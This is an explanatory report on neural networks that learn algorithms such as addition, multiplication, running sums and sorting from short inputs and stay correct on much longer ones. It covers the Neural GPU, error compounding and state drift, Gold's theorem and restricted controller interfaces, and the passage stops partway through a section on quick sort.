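# Neural programs trained on small inputs and tested on inputs thousands of times larger

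## What does it mean to train on small inputs and test on huge ones?

Schoolbook addition works column by column. A person starts at the right, adds the two digits and any carry, writes the last digit of the result underneath, and takes a carry of 0 or 1 into the next column. Anyone who has learned this on three-digit numbers can also add two five-thousand-digit numbers, because the rule is the same for every column. A neural network can also learn to add from examples, often making no mistakes on numbers of the lengths in its training data. Most networks soon go wrong on longer numbers, but a few stay correct at thousands of times the training length.

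A *neural program* is a trained network that carries out an algorithm by applying the same learned rule at each step. *Instance size* is the number of digits, list elements, symbols or graph nodes in one input. A network shows *length generalisation* if it stays correct on inputs larger than any in its training data. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, call generalisation perfect only if the network gives the right answer for any input of any length. Experiments can test only finite lengths, so this report describes their results with the *extrapolation ratio*, which is the largest instance size the network passed in testing divided by the largest in training. A network that trains on three digits and passes at five thousand has a ratio of about 1,670. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*,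 calls the same quantity the "generalization factor" and reports 62,500 for a network that learned parity (whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even) from 16-bit strings and computed it correctly at one million bits, though the test at that length consisted of a single string.

### One pass or many steps

Many networks pass the whole input once through a stack of layers, each with its own learned weights. The number of layers is the same for three digits as for five thousand, so the network cannot use a separate layer for each column of a long number. It has to learn a shortcut that handles all the columns together, and a shortcut that works for short numbers may fail on long ones. A network that applies a learned step repeatedly can take more steps when the input is longer.

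*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs on a task with coloured balls. Five entities each hold a ball of a different colour, pairs of them swap balls, and the network has to work out who holds which ball at the end. All training examples had 2 to 10 swaps. One network had seven separate layers. The other had a single layer that ran once per swap, which made the amount of computation in training about equal. Both got every new example of 2 to 10 swaps right. With 11 to 19 swaps, the repeated layer was still completely right in 90.6% of cases, against 28.1% for the seven-layer network. With 20 to 40 swaps, the scores fell to 4.6% for the repeated layer and 0% for the seven-layer network. Repetition helped the network handle longer inputs, but it still failed on the longest ones. The gain was also fragile, since adding a code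 for each symbol's absolute position cut the repeated layer's score at 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6% to 18.0%.

One run of the network's shared layers does not have to match one step of the algorithm, since each run updates every position at once. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) therefore distinguishes the number of transitions a problem requires from the number of times the network runs those layers.

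### The architectures

A *recurrent network* reads one symbol at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers of fixed length. The same formula computes each new state from the old state and the incoming symbol. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs) are recurrent networks with gates, learned multipliers that set how much of the old state to keep at each step. Memory use stays constant as the input grows, while computation grows in proportion to the input's length. A fixed-size state can hold a carry digit but not a five-thousand-digit number, so many neural programs pair a small network with an external memory such as a tape or a grid of cells. The network, called the *controller*, chooses each action. Its *interface* is what it can read at each step and the instructions it can issue.

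*State space models*, such as the well-known Mamba family, also carry a fixed-size state from symbol to symbol, but they update it using only multiplication and addition. The new state is the old state times a multiplier, plus a term for the current symbol. In Mamba, the multiplier can depend on the current symbol but not on the state. This restriction lets the model process a whole training sequence in parallel. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that running such a model takes constant memory and work proportional to the input's length, whereas a transformer's memory grows linearly and its work quadratically.

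A *transformer* takes in all the symbols together. In its central operation, *attention*, each position computes weights for other positions and takes a weighted average of their contents. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the architecture, stressed the gain in speed, because attention connects all positions in a constant number of sequential operations, while a recurrent layer needs more as the input grows. The quadratic work comes from comparing positions in pairs. Most transformers also add a code for each position, and the codes for positions beyond the training length never occur in training. In an experiment in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), a transformer that reversed strings of 40 symbols without error fell to chance by length 50. A *looped* transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, like the single-layer ball-swapping network.

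*Graph neural networks* work on nodes and the edges between them, such as towns and roads. Every node holds a list of numbers. In each round, every node gathers messages from its neighbours and uses them to update its own list, and all nodes share the same learned function. Memory use and the computation per round grow with the number of nodes and edges. Information travels one edge per round, so if the answer at one node depends on a distant node, the number of rounds has to grow with the distance.

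### Two training signals and a strict score

In *input-output training*, the network gets problems and their answers, with no intermediate steps. It can instead be trained on *traces*, records of the steps that an algorithm takes on one input. Cai and colleagues used traces of addition on a scratchpad with four rows, for the two numbers, the carries and the result. One instruction in the trace adds the current column and writes a digit and, if necessary, a carry. Another moves the pointers that mark the current column one column to the left. The network learns to predict the next instruction from the digits under the pointers and the instruction in progress.

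Traces differ in how much they reveal about the program that produced them. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) recorded only the symbol that an expert program reads, the symbol it writes and the direction in which it moves. The traces omit the expert's internal state, so the network has to develop its own way of storing the carry. They chose traces partly because E. M. Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can identify every computable function from input-output examples, however many it is given. Traces of this kind avoid this limit. Gold's theorem concerns the whole class of computable functions, so it does not rule out learning addition from answers alone.

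Neither signal guarantees that a network learns the intended rule. Papazov and colleagues built controllers for binary addition that reproduce every correct trace on numbers of up to three digits but stop too early on longer ones. Such a controller fits training data of that size as well as a correct one does, so success on long inputs also depends on which of the fitting rules training tends to produce.

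The usual score for algorithms is *exact match*, which counts an answer as right only if every symbol is right. Scores for single symbols are much higher. In the ball-swapping task with 20 to 40 swaps, the repeated layer placed 36.1% of individual balls correctly, where guessing gives 20%, but only 4.6% of its answers had all five correct. The gap between the two scores widens as answers get longer. A network that gets each digit right with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, gets an entire 5,000-digit number right less than 1% of the time.

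A network can have the right rule and still make mistakes when small numerical errors build up over a long run. Wei therefore goes too far in arguing that, for a rule without exceptions, any score below 100% proves that the network has not learned the rule at all. A perfect score, in turn, does not prove that the network will be right on every input. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2021) contrasts classical algorithms, which guarantee their output for every valid input, with networks that sort correctly on certain larger instances but offer no such guarantee. An extrapolation ratio also depends on the pass mark. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, count a length as passed at 90% accuracy, while Papazov and colleagues require every action to be right on every test input.

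### Compounding error

Suppose each step of a run fails independently with probability e, and one failure makes the answer wrong. A run of T steps then succeeds with probability (1 − e)^T. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that this is at most exp(−eT), so the probability of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. To succeed with probability s, the network needs a per-step error probability of 1 − s^(1/T), which is close to −ln(s)/T for long runs.

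The number of steps can be far larger than the input size. The controller that Papazov and colleagues trained reads one cell at a time, and the two numbers lie side by side on its grid, so it must travel from one number to the other and back for each digit position. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up of nines takes it 50,070,010 steps.

| Steps in the run | Step error for a 50% chance of success | Step error for a 99% chance |
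|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,440 | 1 in 99,500 |
| 50,070,010 | 1 in 72 million | 1 in 5 billion |

A network that makes one error per million steps would finish 99.9% of thousand-step runs correctly, but it would have only about a 2 in 10^22 chance of completing the addition of the nines correctly.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to language models, explicitly assuming that the error rate per step is constant, that steps are independent, and that earlier mistakes are never corrected. Its experiments contradicted the first assumption. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked for a running total as words came in. Most models were nearly perfect on the first word, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, got fewer than half of its runs right within 15 words when it answered without written reasoning.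 The error rate rose during a run, and it rose faster when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier answers. Past mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned in writing before each answer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

A neural program's errors at different steps may not be independent, and this can help. Decimal addition has only 200 situations: ten possible digits on top, ten below, and a carry of 0 or 1. A deterministic network gives the same output whenever a situation recurs. If it handles all 200 correctly, its error rate per step is exactly zero, however long the sum. If it mishandles even one, such as 7 plus 8 with a carry, it will still get about 99% of random three-digit sums right but will fail on practically every random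 sum of five thousand digits.

This argument requires the network to return to exactly the same situations, but its hidden state is a list of real numbers, so a carry of 1 might appear as 0.98 in one column and 0.95 in the next. Wei compares the problem to copying a videotape, where each copy adds noise, and the remedy to copying a DVD, where each bit is restored to exactly 0 or 1. In Wei's network, every cell picks its highest-scoring symbol after each step and discards the scores, so an error too small to change the choice disappears. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) also restrict the computation to finitely many predefined states, which lets them prove that the learned algorithms are correct on any input.

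Networks can also learn to correct errors in their own states. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added noise inside recurrent networks during training. This pushed the active neurons to their extreme values, where noise has little effect, and the hidden states formed tight clusters. When the researchers moved a state out of its cluster, it returned within a few steps. Networks trained on strings of at most about 100 symbols kept perfect accuracy on strings of a million, whereas an ordinary LSTM began to fail at around 300,000 on one of the tasks. In a network trained to add in base 4, only one neuron fed back into the next step, presumably the one that held the carry.

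van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed the formation of such states in a recurrent network that learned parity from strings of up to 10 bits. At first the network gave different strings different internal states. Later in training, states that called for the same future outputs merged, until only finitely many remained. From then on the network was equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a fixed rule for moving between them, and the length of the string no longer mattered.

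Some architectures cannot pull a state back in this way. Chung and colleagues studied *state tracking*, which means keeping track of exactly which of finitely many states a process is in as symbols arrive. When a stretch of input leaves the true state unchanged, such as the same swap performed twice, an exact tracker must map each clean state to itself. If the update only multiplies the state and adds to it, as in Mamba, then keeping the clean states fixed also fixes every point on the lines between them. A state that has drifted partway towards a wrong one therefore stays there, and later errors add to the drift. In experiments on three tasks with training up to length 60, recurrent networks with a nonlinear update stayed above the 90% mark up to length 1,000, the longest tested. A two-layer Mamba got no further than 60 on two of the tasks and never learned the third. A few other models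 with the restricted update did reach 1,000 on some tasks, so errors can build up too slowly for a test of that length to detect.

Papazov and colleagues show that a controller whose state is not perfectly clean still chooses the right action as long as that action's lead over the runner-up exceeds the combined effect of the state's deviation and numerical rounding. Based on experiments, they assume that the deviation in their trained networks stays within this limit at every length.

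### From 2014 to 2026

The field in its present form began in 2014 with the Neural Turing Machine of Graves, Wayne and Danihelka. Kant (2018), in *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, describes it as a network that sends read and write commands to an external memory, with every part differentiable so that gradient-based training can adjust it. In 2015 Kaiser and Sutskever introduced the Neural GPU, which repeatedly applies one local update across its whole memory, and Reed and de Freitas introduced the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, which learns from traces. The Differentiable Neural Computer followed in 2016 with a more elaborate memory, and in 2017 Cai and colleagues added recursion to the Neural Programmer-Interpreter. In 2021 *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* gave its name to a line of research on networks that execute classical algorithms, much of it with graph neural networks.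 Many researchers then turned to transformers, first with new position codes and written-out intermediate steps, and later with looped layers. Several 2026 projects aim at exact learning, which means recovering the rule itself instead of a close approximation: Wei's grid of cells with a shared local rule, the controllers of Papazov and colleagues, and the spatial-memory machine of *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*.

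## What can a network learn from questions and answers alone?

Data for input-output training is easy to produce in bulk, because any program that computes the answers can generate it. This kind of training also leaves the network free to find its own method, which may be right or wrong. The Neural GPU of 2015 was the first network to learn long multiplication this way and make no errors in random tests on numbers a hundred times as long as those in its training data.

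### The Neural GPU step by step

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, wrote the two numbers to be added one after the other, lowest bit first. Two d-bit numbers and the plus sign between them make a string of n = 2d + 1 symbols. The network's memory is a grid of cells, n long and 4 wide, and each cell holds 24 numbers. At the start, the first column holds a learned code for each symbol and the other cells hold zeros. Bits with the same place value, such as the lowest bits of the two numbers, are d + 1 cells apart, so the network has to bring them together before it can add them.

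The network then updates all cells at once. A *convolution* computes a weighted sum over each cell and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the grid. The update has the form of a gated recurrent unit, with convolutions inside it:

new state = u · s + (1 − u) · tanh(U ∗ (r · s) + B)

Here s is the old state, ∗ stands for convolution, and U and B are learned weights. Two more convolutions compute the gates u and r from s, with values between 0 and 1. A cell keeps its old content where u is close to 1 and takes the new value where u is close to 0. The gate r sets how much of the old state goes into that new value.

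Each step applies two such updates with different weights, and the network takes n steps. It then reads the first column and picks the highest-scoring symbol for each cell. The network has about 30,000 weights regardless of n, so the same trained network can run on a grid of any length.

The network runs for n steps on an input of length n, so content has time to cross the whole grid even though it moves at most one cell per step. The total work therefore grows with the square of n. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, point out that long multiplication takes more than a linear amount of work, which rules out networks that do only a fixed amount per symbol. Kaiser and Sutskever cite a hand-designed cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all follow one local rule) that multiplies n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n, so a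 suitable rule exists.

For 20-bit numbers the network applies 82 updates in a row, and training has to trace each error in the answer back through all of them. Kaiser and Sutskever used several techniques to make this training work. One is a *curriculum*, which starts with short numbers and moves on to the next length once the network gets, for instance, 90% of its answers completely right. Another is *relaxed parameter sharing*, which lets the steps differ at first. The network cycles through six sets of weights, and a growing penalty pulls the sets together until their average can replace them. Without relaxed parameter sharing, the network had trouble even fitting the training data for multiplication.

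*Dropout* sets a random 6% to 13.5% of the grid's values to zero at every step, which probably makes the network store information redundantly. *Gradient noise* adds random amounts to the weight adjustments. The noise shrinks as training goes on and disappears once every answer is right. The researchers also stretched the range of the gates' values slightly and cut it off at 0 and 1, so that a gate can open or close completely.

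### No errors at 2,000 bits

Kaiser and Sutskever compared the Neural GPU to an LSTM with attention and to a stack-augmented recurrent network, whose extra memory returns the most recently stored item first. They trained on numbers of up to 20 bits, with 10,000 random examples of each length. The table gives exact-match scores.

| Bits per number | Addition: Neural GPU | Addition: stack network | Addition: LSTM with attention | Multiplication: Neural GPU | Multiplication: LSTM with attention |
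|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% | not reported | not reported |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The Neural GPU thus reached an extrapolation ratio of 100, and software limits prevented tests much beyond that. It also learned to copy and reverse strings and to sort bits, with no errors up to 4,001 symbols. For addition, some networks trained on only 100 examples of each length still worked at 200 bits, but multiplication never succeeded with so few examples.

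Each of these scores comes from the best of 729 networks that Kaiser and Sutskever trained, one for every combination of six training settings with three possible values each. Each run also had its own *seed*, the number that determines its random choices, such as the initial weights. Many of the 729 usually handled 40 or even 200 bits, but only a few handled 2,000 without error. Averaging the outputs of five networks almost always gave perfect results on the binary tasks, which suggests that different networks made their mistakes in different places.

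### Long carries and padded zeros

Price and colleagues measured this dependence on luck. They trained each version of the network about 15 times on each of 13 tasks, using different random seeds, and counted the runs that got over 99% of much longer test inputs completely right. The success rate was 41% at the original size and 53% with 128 numbers per cell. Most of the training aids hardly changed it. At the original size, it was 35% without dropout, 43% with gradient noise (which the released code had switched off) and 44% with a single set of weights from the start instead of relaxed sharing. Each figure comes from about 195 runs, so differences of a few points could be chance. Relaxed sharing may well have been essential for multiplication in 2015, but it did not raise the overall success rate on these 13 tasks.

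The original network had failed to learn decimal multiplication. Price and colleagues succeeded by using larger networks and training them to multiply first in base 2, then in base 4, then in base 10. Starting directly in base 10 failed with 128 or 256 numbers per cell and rarely worked with 512.

The next tests used structured probes, which are inputs built to be regular or extreme instead of drawn at random. In a random binary sum, the chance that a carry passes through k columns is about 2^(−k), so random tests almost never include carries longer than about 20 columns. Most networks failed on carries that long, and in decimal sums, where the chance is 10^(−k), most failed beyond about six columns. Schoolbook addition passes a carry along over any distance, but these networks had learned a rule that works only over a limited distance, which is enough for nearly all random sums. Networks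 trained with added examples of long carries could handle carries through 20 columns, the most that 20-digit training numbers allow, but usually not through 30.

One network trained to multiply did well on random 100-digit numbers and computed 2 × 2 correctly, but got 2 × 2 wrong when 99 zeros stood in front of each 2. With such padding, one network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits. All the networks failed on long carries, but the single-digit pairs they got wrong varied with the seed, so averaging several networks can remove the padding errors.

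To test how well a network from a lucky seed could generalize, Price and colleagues trained 1,121 networks from different random seeds on decimal addition and recorded the carry length at which each network's error rate passed 50%. This length was 7 to 9 columns for 94% of the networks. About 5% reached at least 33 columns, 1% reached at least 52, and the best reached 112. They roughly extrapolated that finding a network that carries through 1,000 columns would take 200 million attempts. A power law drawn through the percentages above gives a few million, which is still far too many for a practical search.

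Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, made training the Neural GPU faster and more reliable. They replaced the smooth functions in the update with piecewise-linear ones that reach their limits exactly, and added a small penalty to keep values from getting stuck at those limits. They also added gates that can copy content from a neighbouring cell, which makes it easier to move data along the grid. With these changes, the network no longer needed relaxed parameter sharing. It learned binary multiplication in about 800 training steps, compared with 30,000 for the original.

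All five runs got nearly every bit right on 200-bit numbers. On 2,000-bit numbers, all five got more than 90% of the bits right and two got more than 99%. But even the best run got at least one bit wrong in 19 of 1,024 answers at that length, and most of the five made occasional errors on short inputs, including some from the training set. The straight-line limits mattered most, probably because a value held at its limit is exact. Networks with smooth curves instead fitted the training data easily but did poorly on longer numbers.

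Freivalds and Liepins also trained a network to multiply decimal numbers without a curriculum of bases, by writing each digit as four bits. After training on 5-digit numbers, two of five runs had an error rate below 1% on 50-digit numbers. The longer encoding made the computation about 16 times as large.

### What has happened since

These results are about a decade old. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* summarises this line of work and reports that such networks have also scaled up on mazes and running counts, with the help of "curricula, noise and many restarts". Most of the arithmetic results that have since gone well beyond a ratio of 100 rely on more than answers. For example, the trace-trained controllers of Papazov and colleagues learned binary addition from 25 traces, whereas the Neural GPU used about 200,000 examples. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), an LSTM and a Mamba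 model learned from worked demonstrations of 5-digit sums and then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly, while training without the intermediate steps gave little or no length generalisation.

The closest successor on multiplication is *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026). It trained a cellular automaton with 321 learned weights on numbers of 2 to 6 bits. In a test of 50 random pairs, the automaton correctly multiplied 4,096-bit numbers, which are 683 times as long as the longest training numbers. Training converged with all ten seeds. But the problem was much easier than the Neural GPU's, because the input grid already contained the product of every pair of bits, leaving only the additions and carries, and the training data showed single steps of the correct procedure. The network also rounds every cell to a whole number after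 each step. Transformers and a Mamba model learned the single step perfectly too, but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

Rare failures still occur. *NCPU* (2026) trained cellular automata to add and then checked every possible input. Eleven of 13 four-bit adders were right on all 256 pairs of numbers, and the other two each failed on one pair. Two eight-bit adders failed on 7 and 6 of 65,536 pairs. A test on a thousand random pairs would miss either eight-bit adder's errors about nine times out of ten.

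### A running sum over two million digits

Far higher ratios are possible when a task needs only a small, fixed amount of memory. Thornton, Shey and Su (2026), in *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration*, trained networks to keep a running sum modulo 10, which is the last digit of the total so far. Their network, FRANK, has 507,000 weights and combines a memory, a direct path from input to output, and four recurrent modules that forget at different learned speeds. They trained it on sequences of 5 to 20 random digits and tested it on sequences of two million.

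The network isn't given a procedure, but its training data contains the correct total after every digit. That total is the state the network has to track, so each step can be checked against the data. A multiplication example, by contrast, gives only the final product.

Six of ten FRANK runs, each with a different seed, got every one of two million digits right in all ten test sequences. None of the 50 comparison runs did, a difference that would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0000042). Those runs used ten seeds each for GRUs, Mamba, a modular recurrent design and two cut-down versions of FRANK. The best of them scored 30.3%, compared with 10% for guessing.

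According to Thornton and colleagues, each of the four imperfect FRANK seeds applied a consistent wrong rule. One averaged 84.4%. Another was right for roughly 2,700 digits, then dropped to 67.6% and stayed there. The third scored 20.1%, and the fourth did about as well as guessing. Changing the architecture changed which seeds succeeded. Without the connections between the recurrent modules, three of ten seeds were perfect, and only one of those had also succeeded with the full network.

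Thornton and Shey work at FRANK Autonomous Systems Inc., which shares the network's name, and Su is at the University of California, Berkeley. The company has an interest in the result, so it would be valuable for an outside group to repeat the work, especially the comparison runs. Ordinary recurrent networks can do well on similar tasks with suitable training. Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained such networks with internal noise, and the networks kept perfect accuracy on strings of a million symbols. The 50 comparison runs may therefore have failed as much because of how the networks were trained as because of their design.

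High scores at moderate lengths did not guarantee high scores at much greater lengths. At ten times the training length, the GRUs averaged 96.8% and FRANK 96.6%. Networks that did badly at this length collapsed at greater lengths. Of 13 networks that scored at least 90%, only about half were still perfect at 100,000 times the training length, and two did no better than guessing.

### How recurrent states drift

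A recurrent state *drifts* when small errors move it gradually away from the value it should have. Suppose a network stored the running sum as an angle, with the ten possible totals 36 degrees apart, and turned 0.001 degrees too far at every digit. After 200 digits, ten times the training length, the angle would be off by 0.2 degrees and every answer would still be right. After 18,000 digits it would be off by 18 degrees, halfway to the next total, and the answers would start to go wrong. Errors of the same size but random direction would mostly cancel. They grow with the square root of the number of steps and would typically reach only 1.4 degrees after two million digits. A tiny constant bias is therefore far more dangerous than noise, and a short test cannot detect it. (The example is only an illustration: Thornton and colleagues looked for a circular code of this kind in FRANK's hidden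 states and did not find one.)

Training on short sequences does little to prevent drift. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, analysed recurrent networks with a purely linear update. The new state is a matrix W₁ times the old state plus W₂ times the input, and the output is W₃ times the state. An input that arrived j steps earlier therefore affects the output through the product W₃W₁ʲW₂. Training on sequences of length T fixes this product only for delays within T. If the state is large enough, two networks can give identical outputs on every sequence up to length T and differ by any amount on longer ones.

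The largest eigenvalue of W₁ sets how fast repeated multiplication stretches or shrinks the state. If it is 1.001, a disturbance grows by 2% over 20 steps, too little to affect training much, but about 22,000-fold over 10,000 steps. Kamber and Parhi found that very large learning rates, which mean large weight adjustments at each training step, led to networks that did worse beyond the training length. Among these runs, larger rates also correlated with larger eigenvalues.

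Kamber and Parhi's analysis covers linear networks that predict noisy sequences, so it applies only by analogy to GRUs, which can learn to correct drift in their state. They also measured three generations of Mamba language models, and all three became worse at predicting text beyond their training length of 2,048 tokens.

### Combining the input in pairs

*Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) replaces the long chain of updates with a tree, which leaves less room for drift because fewer updates happen in a row. A learned operation merges the first symbol's code with the second's, the third's with the fourth's, and so on. The same operation then merges the results in pairs until a single list of numbers remains, and the network reads its answer from that list. Eight symbols take three rounds of merging, and two million would take 21.

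This works only if the grouping does not affect the result, a property called *associativity*: (a ∘ b) ∘ c = a ∘ (b ∘ c). An exact solution exists for every task that a finite automaton can perform. Any stretch of input can be represented by a table that gives, for each state the automaton could start in, the state it ends in. Chaining these tables is associative. For the running sum, a stretch's table is determined by the amount it adds modulo 10, and merging two stretches means adding those amounts. Pert and colleagues encourage associativity without enforcing it. Their operation passes the two codes through learned gates and weights, then adds the results. The weights initially leave the codes unchanged.

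The networks trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, with one answer per string, and were tested on strings of 41 to 500. On 18 of 21 tasks, they answered every test string correctly with all three seeds. The other three tasks were to check whether brackets balance without nesting deeper than 6, 8 or 12 levels, and the networks scored 98.5%, 98.1% and 96.0% respectively. Scores rose to 100% on the 6-level task with training strings of up to 60 symbols, and to at least 99.9% on the other two with strings of up to 100.

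Pert and colleagues trace the remaining errors to gaps in the training data. The merging operation has to be right for every pair of stretch types that can occur side by side. Parity has two types, stretches with an even number of ones and stretches with an odd number, which make four ordered pairs. Strings of four symbols already contain all four pairs.

Brackets are much harder. Three numbers describe how a stretch changes the nesting depth: how far it falls below its starting level, how far it rises above that level, and the net change. With a limit of 6 levels, there are 140 possible combinations, plus one type for stretches that always break the rules, which gives nearly 20,000 ordered pairs of types to merge. With a limit of 12, there are more than 670,000. Not all of these pairs can arise in a balanced tree, but many require long stretches. Pert and colleagues counted the pairs for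 the 6-level task and found that many that occur in strings of 480 to 500 symbols were rare or missing in strings of 10 to 40. Training provides no direct evidence about how to merge a pair that never occurs in the training strings.

Coverage of the possible situations in training does not fully explain the results. In the 6-level task, a network that reads one symbol at a time can meet only 16 situations (eight states times two kinds of bracket), yet the plain recurrent networks in the same experiment averaged 97.1%. The tests also stop at 12.5 times the training length, and in the running-sum experiment, results near that length did not show whether a network would keep working on longer inputs or eventually fail. On nested operations on lists of digits, a task beyond finite automata, every network that Pert and colleagues tested lost accuracy past its training length.

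### What Gold's theorem rules out

These failures raise the question of whether answers contain enough information. Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can identify every computable function from input-output examples. In his setting, a learner receives an endless list of inputs with their correct outputs and, after each pair, outputs a program as its current guess. The learner succeeds if it eventually outputs a correct program and never changes it again.

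Suppose some learner succeeded for every computable function. An adversary could then build a function, value by value, that defeats it. After any finite list of values, the adversary considers two continuations, all zeros and all ones. Both are computable and they differ, so the learner must end up with different programs for them. At least one continuation therefore makes the learner abandon its current guess. The adversary follows that continuation until the guess changes, then starts again. The resulting function is computable because the adversary's procedure is a program, yet the learner never settles on a guess.

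The adversary must be free to pick any computable function. If the target is always addition, a learner succeeds by outputting an addition program from the start. A learner can also succeed on any class of functions that a program can list, provided every program on the list always finishes. It outputs the first program on the list that agrees with all the pairs so far. Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Recursive Functions*, show that no such list contains every computable function, because one can always define a new function whose value at each x is one more than that of the x-th function on the list.

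Papazov and Flammarion (2025) prove in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* that the functions computable in polynomial time, including addition, multiplication and sorting, can be learned from inputs and outputs alone. They also show that a rough upper bound on the running time for each example is enough to remove Gold's obstacle in general. The Neural GPU has such a bound built in, since it always takes n steps on an input of length n.

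These positive results are of little practical use. The learner eventually settles on a program, but it can't tell when it has, and trying programs one by one would take far too long. Any finite training set also fits some wrong rules. For example, the sums of all pairs of 20-bit numbers fit both schoolbook addition and a rule that drops a carry after 20 columns.

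## Why does restricting what the network sees make sorting scale?

A wrong rule that fits the training data often relies on something a correct rule would ignore, such as the length of the input. A designer can rule out many wrong rules by hiding that information from the network. Li, Gimeno and colleagues tried this on sorting in *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* (2020). They trained two controllers on lists of 10 to 20 elements. One saw comparisons between all the elements and failed on every test list of 40 or more. The other saw only a few comparisons at a time and sorted every test list of 1,000.

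### Seeing every pair

Both controllers are *policies*. A policy takes the visible state s and gives a probability to each possible instruction a. The network first chooses a type of instruction and then its arguments, such as which elements to swap:

p(a | s) = p(type | s) · p(arguments | type, s)

Ordinary software around the network, called the environment, carries out the instruction and computes the new visible state. The controller then chooses the next instruction. The run ends when the environment detects that the list is in order or after n² steps, where n is the number of elements, so the controller never has to decide when to stop.

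Both controllers receive only the results of comparisons, not the numbers in the list, so a rule learned on the numbers 0 to 19 applies equally to numbers in the millions.

For every pair of elements, the *full view* shows which comes first in the list and which is larger. The controller is a graph neural network with one node per element and an edge between every two nodes. Its only instruction swaps any two elements. It learned from the traces of a teacher program that puts the smallest element in first place, then the second smallest in second place, and so on.

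This controller sorted all 100 test lists at lengths 10 and 20, averaging 16.6 swaps at length 20. It sorted 72% of lists with 5 elements, 33% of lists with 30, and no lists with 40, 50 or 1,000. On lists of 40 it used all 1,600 permitted steps, although the teacher never needs more than 39 swaps at that length. One likely reason is that each node averages the messages from all the others. If an element is one place away from where it belongs, only one of its comparisons is affected, and a single comparison counts for less in the average as the list grows.

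### Four positions and three instructions

In the *interface view*, the environment keeps four index variables, v₁ to v₄, each marking a position in the list. At the start, v₁ and v₃ mark the first element, and v₂ and v₄ mark the last. For each of the six pairs of variables, the controller's input shows how the two positions compare and how the two elements compare. For each variable, it also shows how the marked element compares with its left and right neighbours, or that a neighbour is missing. The input consists only of these 20 comparisons, encoded as 68 bits, regardless of the list's length.

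There are three types of instruction. SwapWithNext(i) swaps the element at vᵢ with its right neighbour, MoveVar(i, ±1) moves vᵢ one place right or left, and AssignVar(i, j) sets vᵢ to the position of vⱼ. With four variables, this makes 28 possible instructions. A small feedforward network with three hidden layers chooses among them. It has no recurrent memory, so its choice depends only on the current view. Any information carried between steps has to be stored in the index variables, which are whole numbers and so don't accumulate small errors.

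Li and colleagues wrote versions of bubble sort and insertion sort for this interface. Bubble sort sweeps through the list from left to right and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. A controller that has learned to imitate it sorts the list [3, 1, 2] in three steps:

| Step | List | v₁ | v₂ | Comparisons that decide the step | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [3, 1, 2] | 1 | 3 | v₁ is left of v₂; its element is larger than the next | SwapWithNext(1) |
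| 2 | [1, 3, 2] | 1 | 3 | v₁ is left of v₂; its element is smaller than the next | MoveVar(1, +1) |
| 3 | [1, 3, 2] | 2 | 3 | v₁ is left of v₂; its element is larger than the next | SwapWithNext(1) |

The list is now [1, 2, 3], and the environment ends the run. A list such as [3, 2, 1] needs a second sweep. When v₁ reaches v₂, the controller moves v₂ one place left, because the largest element is already at the end. It then returns v₁ to the start, which v₃ still marks. On a list of a thousand elements, the controller makes the same few decisions many more times.

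The interface controller was trained on the same lengths as the full-view controller and sorted every test list from 5 to 1,000 elements, an extrapolation ratio of 50. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the view, because the two controllers also had different instructions and different kinds of network. Li and colleagues credit the view and the instructions together.

### Quick sort and function calls

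The three instructions limit how fast any controller can sort. In a randomly ordered list, n(n − 1)/4 pairs of elements are in the wrong order on average. Swapping two neighbours corrects at most one pair, so sorting 1,000 elements takes about 250,000 swaps.

Quick sort needs far fewer steps on long lists. It picks one element, the pivot, moves smaller elements to its left and larger ones to its right, and then sorts each side in the same way. If the pivot in [3, 1, 2] is the last element, 2, then 1 moves to its left and 3 to its right, and the list is sorted.

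To make this possible, Li and colleagues added instructions to swap the elements that any two index variables point to, to call a function, and to return from it. Each call specifies the function to run and the positions to pass to it, such as the two ends of the part to sort. The environment stores the caller's index variables on a stack and restores them when the function returns. The controller sees which of two functions it is in, but has to learn what to do inside each.

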